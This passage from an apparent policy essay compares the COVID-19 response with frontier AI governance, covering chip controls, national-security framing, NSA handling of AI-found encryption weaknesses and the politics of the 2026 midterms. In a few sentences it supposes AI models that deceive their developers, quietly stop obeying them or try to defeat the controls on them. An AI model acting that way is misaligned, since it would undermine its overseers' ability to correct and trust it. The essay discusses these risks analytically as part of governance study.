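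Export controls on AI chips suffered from thin staffing, poor data and late correction of mistakes, as the COVID-19 response did, even though a different department ran them under a better statute and had far fewer companies to regulate. That supports the inference from COVID-19 to AI governance. These are also fairly ordinary problems, which Congress could reduce with money and a longer planning horizon.

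By contrast, the government dropped the diffusion rule, cleared the H200 and suspended the affiliates rule because it had decided that other things, such as sales for American companies and a truce with China, were worth more than the controls, not because it was unable to carry them out. Someone who thinks the chips are dangerous can call these reversals bad, but a survey of pandemic blunders would not have predicted them, and extra staff would not have prevented them. Nor would more inspectors have brought the Megaspeed listing forward, since BIS had already inspected the company by June 2025.

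## What a national-security framing changes

American officials defend the chip controls on national-security grounds, and some people expect the same framing to help governments handle AI better than they handled COVID-19. LawrenceC argued this in 2022, replying to Nate Soares's post on warning shots. LawrenceC thought the US government already took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it saw AI as a security issue, especially in relation to China. In LawrenceC's view, policymakers who had never cared much about preventing a pandemic might care enough about AI to listen to experts and make a serious effort.

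Jan Kulveit had a related reason for hope. COVID-19 harmed people and some businesses, but it did not threaten states, and some states even gained power during it. In some scenarios it may become clear that AI could destroy states too, and Kulveit thought governments might respond better to such a danger.

Governments took COVID-19 seriously once it arrived. The US Congress approved trillions of dollars in relief, whereas the federal centre that tests frontier models had about $15 million for 2026. LawrenceC's claim is more plausible if it is only about prevention, on which governments had spent little before 2020.

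### Securitisation

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this kind of framing *securitisation*. Someone with authority, such as a president, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, often the state, and argues that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The threat doesn't have to be real, so securitisation is weak evidence of how dangerous an issue is. The three scholars were wary of securitisation and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and bargain.

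Treating an issue as a matter of national security can bring money, emergency powers, secrecy and different agencies. It also tends to remove stages at which a court, a legislature or another department can block a decision.

| What the framing can bring | Pandemic response | Frontier AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Advance orders for vaccines worth billions of dollars | A request to nearly double the budget of BIS for 2027 |
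| Emergency powers | Orders for medical supplies under the Defense Production Act | A duty to report large training runs, under the same act, until January 2025 |
| Fewer veto points | Vaccine contracts exempt from many normal purchasing rules | Chip rules issued without prior consultation |
| Secrecy | Early White House meetings that were reportedly classified | Classified tests of how well models can hack |
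| Different agencies | The Defense Department, in Operation Warp Speed | The NSA and the director of national intelligence |

### The pandemic as a war

Every row of the table has an entry for the pandemic, which weakens the claim that the security framing sets AI apart. In March 2020 President Trump called himself a wartime president, and President Macron told the French that they were at war. That month Trump also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president make companies prioritize government orders, to order General Motors to make ventilators. Officials later used it to give vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies.

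Operation Warp Speed went furthest in treating the pandemic as a military problem. It began in May 2020 with an army general, Gustave Perna, in charge of operations and a former drug company executive, Moncef Slaoui, as chief adviser. Companies normally wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production, but Warp Speed ordered doses of several vaccines and paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. The government stood to lose money on any vaccine that failed, but would have doses ready of any that worked.

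Zelikow, writing for the Covid Crisis Group, attributed the programme's success to managing these purchases "like a national security enterprise". He also called the programme a belated initiative, improvised by career officials, outside experts and a few mavericks in the administration.

If Zelikow is right, security management explains a success within the pandemic response and is not a difference between the two fields. The comparison within the United States is also unusually clean, because the same president led the country through the shortages of tests and masks and through the vaccine programme within a year. Talk of war surrounded both, but such talk evidently does little unless someone then organises the response. Only the vaccine programme had generals, contracts and a single plan, and Zelikow complained that the country had otherwise fought "without an army or a battle plan".

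Britain's experience gives reason to doubt the security part of his explanation. Its Vaccine Taskforce sat in the business department under a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, and Britain started vaccinating before the United States did. The British and American programmes both ordered early from several makers and gave their leaders unusual freedom. Those features may have mattered more than military leadership, although in Washington a military programme may have been the easiest way to get them.

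Warp Speed's success was also in delivering vaccines. A general's ability to move them across a country does not show that a security agency can judge an AI model or write a standard for one. Zelikow found that "go it alone" national approaches backfired during the pandemic, even for American businesses. A security framing makes such approaches more tempting, because it encourages officials to see other countries as rivals.

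### Security agencies and the race with China

Another commenter in the 2022 discussion doubted that LawrenceC's point was good news for safety, asking how it would help if the United States, trying to beat China, built an uncontrollable AI first. On this view, American officials were accepting the danger in order to stay ahead, more than overlooking it.

Governments disagreed about much in 2020, but they agreed that the virus was the threat. With AI, officials can see the threat as the technology or as a rival country that has more of it. The first view supports slowing AI development and the second supports speeding it up, so we can't predict what officials will do just from knowing that they regard AI as a security matter.

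Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, warns in his book *Four Battlegrounds* that the United States could cede military dominance if it moves too slowly. But in a TIME profile he said he also worried about accidents with powerful AI systems, including weapons, and admitted that this was a minority opinion among national-security people. That is only one insider's impression, but it supports the commenter's fear.

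Security policy has also produced restraint. Defence and foreign ministries handle arms control, and its supporters usually defend it as serving the national interest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop the largest AI training runs everywhere by restricting access to computing power. It draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls. It also cites pandemic-era vaccine coordination. It doesn't assume governments are willing to adopt the plan.

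Some writers on AI policy expect the greatest danger when officials are fairly alarmed about AI, but not enough to want to slow it down. Officials who see AI as a powerful weapon will want to get it first. They will favour slowing down only if they come to fear the AI itself, or if they conclude that a race would provoke a rival to attack. If this is right, getting security agencies interested in AI could increase the danger before reducing it.

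### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two disputes in 2026 give some idea of how American security officials behave. The first began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to assure it that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of its systems.

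Courts disagreed about whether it could. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

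Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws. Together they suggest that there are fewer ways to block a security power than a health rule, but there are still some. The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule about ten weeks after the agency published it. The Pentagon kept one of its two designations, even though another judge had found that officials were punishing a company for what it said. Speed may be useful in an emergency, but the Pentagon could act just as quickly in a dispute over contract terms.

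The case is poor evidence about expertise, since nobody had to work out what a model could do, but it is better evidence about aims, and there it favours the sceptical commenter. An army can legitimately worry that a supplier might change or withdraw a system during a war. But a developer's control over its models also lets it correct or stop a dangerous one. The Commerce Department had relied on that control in June, when its letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in an evening. The Pentagon treated the same control as a threat, and many people would count the restrictions it rejected as safety measures.

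### AI and the weaknesses in encryption

The government's response to AI-found weaknesses in cryptography is more encouraging. That response became public in December 2026. Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and military orders with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. In July, Anthropic had openly published two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

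Other work from that summer stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

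VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said they had. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October, when the company was asking the appeals court to reconsider its designation as a security risk. Google's research nearly stopped in November.

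On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies told the public that AI companies had found problems in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

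#### Speed

Officials slowed a line of research at the leading American companies before any known attack had used it. In the pandemic response and the Medicare breach, by contrast, governments reacted to something that had already happened. The public warning also came sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates.

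The speed owed much to years of earlier work by civilians. NIST began an open competition for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024, so when the warning came, officials could tell everyone what to switch to. Tests and masks lacked this kind of preparation in 2020. NIST also did the work in public, inviting cryptographers around the world to attack the candidate methods.

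Adoption had lagged far behind the standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that a June executive order gave agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027.

#### Expertise

The NSA was well suited to this problem because its main job is breaking and protecting codes. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. CAISI, by contrast, has a small budget and no permanent director. This difference is a real argument for giving security agencies responsibility for AI.

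But cryptography is close to the best case for that argument. The NSA's experience of codes does not make it good at judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its own developers. The rest of the government also struggled to explain what was happening. In a joint statement, the federal bodies said that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, an NSA press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) described "a significant threat", and the agency urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to accelerate their move immediately. Many readers did not know what to make of this, as the headline *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) indicates. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

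An organisation may need to hurry even if nobody can break its codes yet, because spies can store encrypted data today and read it when better methods arrive. But the NSA did not name the affected systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), so people had to guess from fragments of information. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised everyone to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common encryption methods, was affected. The NSA's guidance meanwhile suggested that a larger version of RSA might do as a stopgap.

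The cryptography advice was still better than the early advice on masks, because moving to the new standards is sensible whatever the secret turns out to be. In 2020, officials told the public not to wear masks, even though masks would have helped.

#### Aims

The pause, which the NSA requested, is evidence that security agencies won't always choose to race. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The delay applies to one line of research and not to Anthropic's models in general, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the American lead has gone. Still, officials accepted a delay in the competition with China to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

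Geo News reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and let the agency see any significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide such matters. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The United States tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s and gave up.

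Soghoian's objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short delay, which could give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. The first look is harder to defend as a safety measure. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into other people's, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses to itself, whereas health ministries in 2020 had no use for the virus. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly exploited for years before its hacking tool leaked.

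VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, Washington controls frontier models more tightly than its voluntary published rules suggest, and the lack of binding rules is weaker evidence of inaction than it seemed. VandeHei considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may be right about that case, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back the right models or let a worse one through.

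Security agencies most easily recognise dangers that are new weapons, attacks on infrastructure or sudden gains in military power. They would recognise the danger of a model that could break American codes, but might not recognise the danger of one that quietly stopped obeying its developers, at least until it did something that looked like an attack. Until then, people outside those agencies would have to make the case for treating it as an emergency.

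## Political salience and polarisation

Outsiders can more easily persuade officials to treat frontier AI as an emergency when voters are paying attention, unless the parties have already taken sides. Political salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue compared with others, and polarisation is how far opinion on it divides along party lines. COVID-19 became both salient and polarised within months, so people who draw lessons from it often treat the two as one thing. Few voters noticed AI risk until 2026, when its salience rose quickly, and it isn't yet clear how far the issue will divide the parties.

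### How much voters cared

When the Associated Press surveyed voters at the November 2020 election, about four in ten named the pandemic as the most important issue facing the country, more than named the economy. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten named the state of democracy.

The figures for AI were far lower. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the late polls. When the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue, less than 0.5% chose AI or data centres, placing them joint 19th. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. These results are compatible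 because voters can consider an issue a major factor without considering it the most important one.

Even 3% is a lot for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. Campaigns acted as if it mattered more than that. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

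### Party splits in 2020 and 2026

The table compares polls from the two periods. The pandemic figures come from the Pew Research Center, which counts people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. Gallup ran the 2025 AI poll, and the latest AI figures come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Question | Date | Adults asked | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
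|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is a major threat to the population's health | 10–16 March 2020 | 8,914 | 59% | 33% | 26 |
| The same | 13–19 July 2020 | 10,211 | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| I wore a mask in shops all or most of the time | 4–10 June 2020 | 9,654 | 76% | 53% | 23 |
| The same | 3–16 August 2020 | 13,200 | 92% | 76% | 16 |
| Keep AI safety rules even if development is slower | April–May 2025 | 3,128 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
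| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, but their reported mask-wearing became more similar. Many states and large shops began to require masks that summer, so a rule can change what people do even as their opinions diverge.

The partisan split over the pace of AI is almost the same size as the split over masks in June 2020. The match is partly a coincidence, because the AI question concerns opinion and the mask question concerns behaviour, but it still gives reason to doubt that AI has escaped partisanship. The gap on AI also looks wider than in 2025, though the two AI questions are too different to show a trend.

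On other questions the parties agree. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

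Agreement on a general aim may not last once the aim requires sacrifices. In late March 2020, large majorities in both parties supported closing schools. Nobody has yet asked American voters to give up much to control AI.

### Quiet politics

Low political salience favours companies, though it may also let specialists make policy with less pressure from politicians. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that when few voters are watching, organised managers mostly get to write the rules that apply to them, because they have better lobbyists and legislators defer to their knowledge of the subject. He thought these advantages mattered more than campaign donations. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he summed up the argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

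Governments hand technical questions to committees on which company managers often sit, and reporters ask those managers to explain the issue. If news coverage then makes voters care, politicians start to fear that they will lose their seats if they defer to a company. Business can still win when the public is paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) gives the example of a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax, which business associations helped to defeat by saying it would kill small firms. The public can follow only a few issues at a time, so most rules are still made with little public attention.

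The politics of pandemic preparedness were quiet before 2020, but they fit this account badly because hardly any industry opposed preparedness. Experts had plenty of room to write plans, but they lacked voters who would punish a finance minister for letting a stockpile expire. Once the virus arrived, the politics became very noisy, and restaurants, cinemas and airlines couldn't stop governments from imposing closures and travel restrictions, although many got generous relief. The attention didn't last. When the American emergency ended, Zelikow wrote that the pandemic had left both parties' policy agendas almost unchanged.

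Quiet politics is more of a danger in AI because a powerful industry has a direct interest in the rules. Eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026). Quiet politics also favours those who want no change. Hillier, in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, cites figures in which 81% of American advocates defending the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. Opponents of AI regulation are defending the status quo at the federal level, since there are few binding rules.

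Experts got some of the policies they wanted while few voters were paying attention, but policies won this way are easy to reverse. President Trump could revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI without losing votes, because hardly anyone had based their vote on it.

The industry's lobbying in Brussels had mixed results. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (November 2023) accused companies of lobbying fiercely behind closed doors to leave the most advanced systems unregulated. A few weeks later, negotiators included those systems in the Act. ChatGPT had been out for a year by then, so AI regulation was no longer such a low-profile issue.

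The AI industry is also divided, which weakens it further. Culpepper points out that when Britain's government made clear it would reform the big banks after the financial crisis, each bank began defending its own structure instead of the banks' shared interests. AI companies already fund opposite sides of the debate over regulation, so a determined government might be able to play them off against each other in the same way.

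Culpepper's later book with Taeku Lee, *Billionaire Backlash*, suggests that corporate scandals could turn the public's vague support for regulation into pressure on politicians. Karpf, in *book review billionaire backlash*, explains its central claim that a scandal that doesn't fit existing party lines can lead people to act on opinions they already held. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a scandal of this kind. It only had to get the public's attention, because most Americans had told Gallup a year earlier that they wanted AI safety rules.

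### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. AI companies and their investors had spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

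The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate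 the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry got the result it wanted in the race but damaged its own position by drawing attention to an issue that had received little.

By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount was the $4.8 million Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future had already reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

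White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns against trusting the win rates that such groups announce. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake reported success in about 92% of its races, but it reached that figure by backing candidates who were always going to win. About half its money went to candidates who lost. White also thinks that much of these groups' leverage comes from politicians' fear of them, and that these defeats should reduce that fear.

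Still, the results are weaker evidence against the industry than they look. Republicans did badly almost everywhere, and most of those backed in close races by either AI network, industry or safety, lost. If Culpepper is right that lobbying and deference matter more than donations, a company whose candidates lose can still write much of the next bill.

#### Did AI change any votes?

Before the election, safety groups said that AI would sway votes, and industry groups replied that people didn't dislike AI enough for that. Hashim and colleagues took a position between the two, because AI fed into worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. After the results, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information, in *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, attributed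 the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

The polls support Hashim's more cautious reading. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but this could easily be because Democrats were more likely to oppose one. Most Republicans in the exit polls didn't want one nearby either, and they still voted Republican.

Frontier AI governance also covers much more than data centres. A politician can please voters who are angry about electricity bills by blocking a data centre, without requiring anyone to test a model. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that AI politics "will be about politics, not AI", and is sceptical of the hopes that safety advocates place in greater salience. The midterms fit that description fairly well, but the campaign gave members of Congress a reason to take some position on AI, which few of them needed to do in 2024.

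### What made the pandemic partisan

High salience helps only if the issue doesn't become partisan, so it matters why COVID-19 did. Zelikow and the Covid Crisis Group think toxic politics was more a result of the poor American response than its cause, and they reject the common view that politics was the main obstacle. In their account, officials who lacked tests and data resorted to blunt measures, and the bad results fed a toxic politics that divided the country further.

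Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, place more of the blame on how the educated elite argued. *Pandemic Exposes a Deeper Sickness*, an admiring New York Sun column about their book *In Covid's Wake*, summarises their main points. Officials invoked science to settle questions about values, such as how much schooling to give up for fewer infections. Restrictions suited people who could work from home, while about a third of the workforce had to keep working in person. Scientists, journalists and universities treated dissent as immoral. When three epidemiologists proposed concentrating protection on the old and sick, the head of the National Institutes of Health called them "fringe".

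Macedo and Lee also report that states with stricter rules did not have lower death rates. This can't settle whether restrictions worked, because states with worse outbreaks had more reason to be strict, and a measure of strictness can miss timing, which was Hallett's main concern in Britain. Their complaint about the debate holds whether or not restrictions worked. It also suggests another route to partisanship, in which experts dismissed people's objections and those people turned to whichever party would listen.

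The split probably began because Republicans were following President Trump, who had spent weeks playing the virus down, and because the early outbreaks in places like Seattle and New York felt distant to many of them. By mid-March 2020, Democrats were already 26 percentage points more likely than Republicans to see the virus as a major threat. No state had yet ordered everyone to stay at home, so a backlash against lockdowns can't have caused the split. The CDC's test had failed by then, but this doesn't explain why Republicans were the less worried party.

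Britain is another difficulty for the Covid Crisis Group's account. Governments there also acted too late, but British voters never divided by party over the virus as Americans did. Incompetence probably widened the American split after March, when the gap grew to 39 points, but it doesn't seem to be enough to start such a split.

### What each account predicts for AI

The Covid Crisis Group holds that the best protection against partisanship is a competent agency already in place before an emergency. Officials who can identify one dangerous model don't have to restrict everything. Without that ability, they are left with blunt measures like the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which caused every customer to lose access to two models.

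Macedo and Lee's argument implies that competence won't be enough to govern AI well. Tests can estimate how dangerous a model is, but a country still has to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster medical research, and how many job losses to tolerate. If safety advocates present their answers as what the science demands, or treat opponents as corrupt, they could repeat the mistake made during the pandemic. Secrecy makes this worse, because people can't properly debate a test that is classified.

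Party leaders seem to have set the direction of polarisation over the pandemic in early 2020, but their signals on AI are still mixed. In September 2026 Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". But Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said the country must slow down AI development, and a super PAC that Trump funds attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee on energy and commerce, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

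Voters do not clearly favour one party on AI either. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. This could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and become responsible for any AI bill. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to split. That would make laws harder to pass, but it would also make public opinion less likely to divide along party lines.

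### Two forecasts

Wei Dai correctly predicted in 2020 that AI risk would become politicised. AI is now a subject of attack advertisements and presidential insults, and each side has tens of millions of dollars behind it. If he meant a split like the one over COVID-19, he was only half right, because voters in both parties still want AI under human control. He also expected a dangerous AI to find human allies. The people who fight regulation have mostly done so for money, for growth or to stay ahead of China, and none is known to be working on behalf of an AI.

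Dai also assumed that politicisation would make the response worse, but so far that looks doubtful. The federal reporting duty that dated from before AI was a prominent political issue did not last. After one election in which AI was prominent, Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that makes testing compulsory, although Trump would still have to sign it. The bill may not pass, but few people would have made that forecast in 2024.

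In late 2023, Matthew Barnett took nearly the opposite view to Dai's. He thought people worried about AI had wrongly assumed that the rest of humanity would pay too little attention to it. Biden's order, a British summit and talk of legislation convinced him that society would give AI close to the attention and diligence it deserved. He advised effective altruists to work on making rules thoughtful rather than on getting rules passed, and preferred careful policy work to broad public campaigns.

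Barnett was right, if early, about the attention AI would receive, and much closer than those who expected people to shrug off each new incident. His expectation that policymakers would be diligent has held up better in the EU and California than in the US federal government, where his main piece of evidence, the executive order on AI, was revoked in January 2025. His advice looks worse than his forecast, because the order was the kind of expert-led policy he favoured, and it lacked public support when it needed it.

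Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. This prediction is easier to check. No federal rule of that kind exists yet, and the deadline is eight years away.

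## Whether AI is harder to govern than pandemic risk

Even if Congress passes the rules Barnett expects, they may not be enough if AI is harder to control than anything governments have dealt with before. Nate Soares starts from this possibility in his argument from an easier task to a harder one. The strength of his argument depends on what makes AI harder to control, because some kinds of difficulty hinder regulators much more than others.

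### Advantages that governments had over the virus

After Jan Kulveit argued that a sensible pandemic response was within human reach, another participant listed reasons why COVID-19 had been an easier challenge than AI, including that people already understood roughly what a virus does and had lived through earlier outbreaks. Kulveit replied that people had mildly confused ideas about the small-scale mechanics and often highly confused ideas about exponential growth. He and his colleagues had made an educational game about exponential growth, and some policymakers told them it was what helped them understand, a year into the pandemic. Familiarity with flu also misled people into dismissing the virus as no worse. But people also draw misleading comparisons between AI and earlier technologies, such as railways and electricity, so I would count familiarity as a small advantage for pandemic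 response.

The same list included cheap countermeasures, such as giving everyone good masks and closing borders. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. Tests and incident reports cost little next to a training run, but they mostly reveal dangers without removing them. A regulator that finds a model deceiving its developers can forbid its release, but it can't order the company to apply a fix that doesn't exist yet. This seems to me one of the pessimists' better points. It is weaker as an inference from COVID-19, though, because many governments were slow to use the cheap measures they had and largely wasted the advantage. Lacking such measures for AI should therefore make less difference to the outcome than it would if governments had used them well.

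A virus also can't plan. It mutates by chance, whereas chip smugglers forge records, and a sufficiently capable AI might try to defeat the controls on it. The ability of companies and smugglers to plan partly helps the regulator, because anyone who thinks ahead can be deterred. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed within weeks of investigators asking for its sales records. That kind of pressure can't work on a virus, and nobody knows whether a threat would deter a misbehaving AI. Experience with the pandemic doesn't help answer that question.

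Experts agree that pandemics kill people but disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Soares called the argument for expecting one much murkier and more abstract. Kulveit's critic added that AI raises more divisive questions than COVID-19 did, including whether AI systems have rights, whose values they should have, and how to weigh very long-term benefits against short-term costs. A government can require tests without settling any of these questions, but it will struggle to justify an expensive restriction while respected scientists say the danger is imaginary. Agreement among experts did not guarantee prompt action in 2020 either, when British ministers acted late despite long-standing predictions of a second wave.

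Feedback is slower with AI as well. When a government closed schools and businesses, officials could see within a few weeks whether hospital admissions were falling. With a rule on frontier models, nobody may be able to tell for years whether it prevented a disaster or did nothing. Pandemic prevention has the same problem. If a government cancels an experiment on bird flu, nobody can tell whether that prevented an outbreak. Slow feedback therefore makes governing AI harder than responding to an outbreak, but not clearly harder than preventing one.

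### The money in AI and the nuclear comparison

Soares was especially worried about the enormous economic interests behind AI. Public grants often pay for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, and he thought the main force behind gain-of-function research was half a dozen scientists who found it cool and possibly helpful. LawrenceC, who was more hopeful than Soares about policy in general, shared this worry. AI research is much more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and it earns money, whereas weapons are expensive to maintain.

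Profits make an industry hard to shut down, but they are less of an obstacle to regulating it. Airlines and drug companies make a lot of money under licensing systems, and a drug company has good reason to cooperate with a regulator whose approval it needs to sell anything. LawrenceC had heard academics argue that the profit motive makes AI easier to slow down, because if companies invest in expectation of outsized returns, heavy regulation would lower those expectations and reduce investment. LawrenceC wasn't convinced, partly because the US government was too worried about China to hold back its own industry.

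How much the money at stake matters therefore depends on what AI safety requires. If testing, security and the occasional recall are enough, frontier AI resembles other rich industries that governments regulate. But if companies must stop building more powerful models for years, governments would have to give up a great deal of wealth to avert a danger that experts dispute, which would be harder than responding to the pandemic was.

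Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument about wealth by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He accepted that governments might be able to control AI chips if the supply chain is narrow enough. Nuclear technology had similar bottlenecks, since only some countries could mine uranium and centrifuges were hard to build outside the developed world. But he said nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" once someone turned up the gold past an unpredictable threshold.

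Yudkowsky said he would be much more cheerful about a few great powers controlling advanced AI if three things were different:

- AI would produce wealth, but more powerful AI would produce no more of it.
- AI would consist entirely of hardware, with no software that could keep getting many times more efficient.
- The button that destroys the world would have a clear label.

In his view, these changes would make AI about as hard to control as nuclear weapons. The condition about wealth is the hardest to meet, because a company with a good model can usually earn more from a better one. Better software weakens chip controls, as Sastry and colleagues also recognised, but slowly enough that the controls can still gain time. Governments can do most about the label. Officials can already measure hacking ability fairly well, and better tests for other dangers would show more clearly where the threshold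 lies. These conditions have little to do with how well governments handled COVID-19, so Yudkowsky's comparison supports pessimism about AI but does not make the pandemic stronger evidence for it.

### Dangers that people can choose not to create

Rohin Shah pointed out one way in which AI is easier to govern than pandemic risk. A dangerous AI arises only if somebody builds it, so governance could in principle prevent every AI emergency. New diseases keep appearing whatever governments do, since viruses pass from animals to humans however careful laboratories are.

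This is a real advantage, but using it requires every developer capable of building a dangerous system either to build it safely or not to build it. One failure could be enough, particularly if the developer publishes the weights. Prevention is also harder because the people who have to hold back are the ones who would profit from going ahead.

Gain-of-function research is the part of pandemic policy that most resembles AI, because scientists create the danger and could choose not to. Experts also dispute how large the danger is, and nobody sees the outbreaks that a restriction prevents. The main difference is that very few people get rich from altering viruses. If governments can't restrict even this research, Shah's advantage looks much less useful.

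### The test Soares proposed

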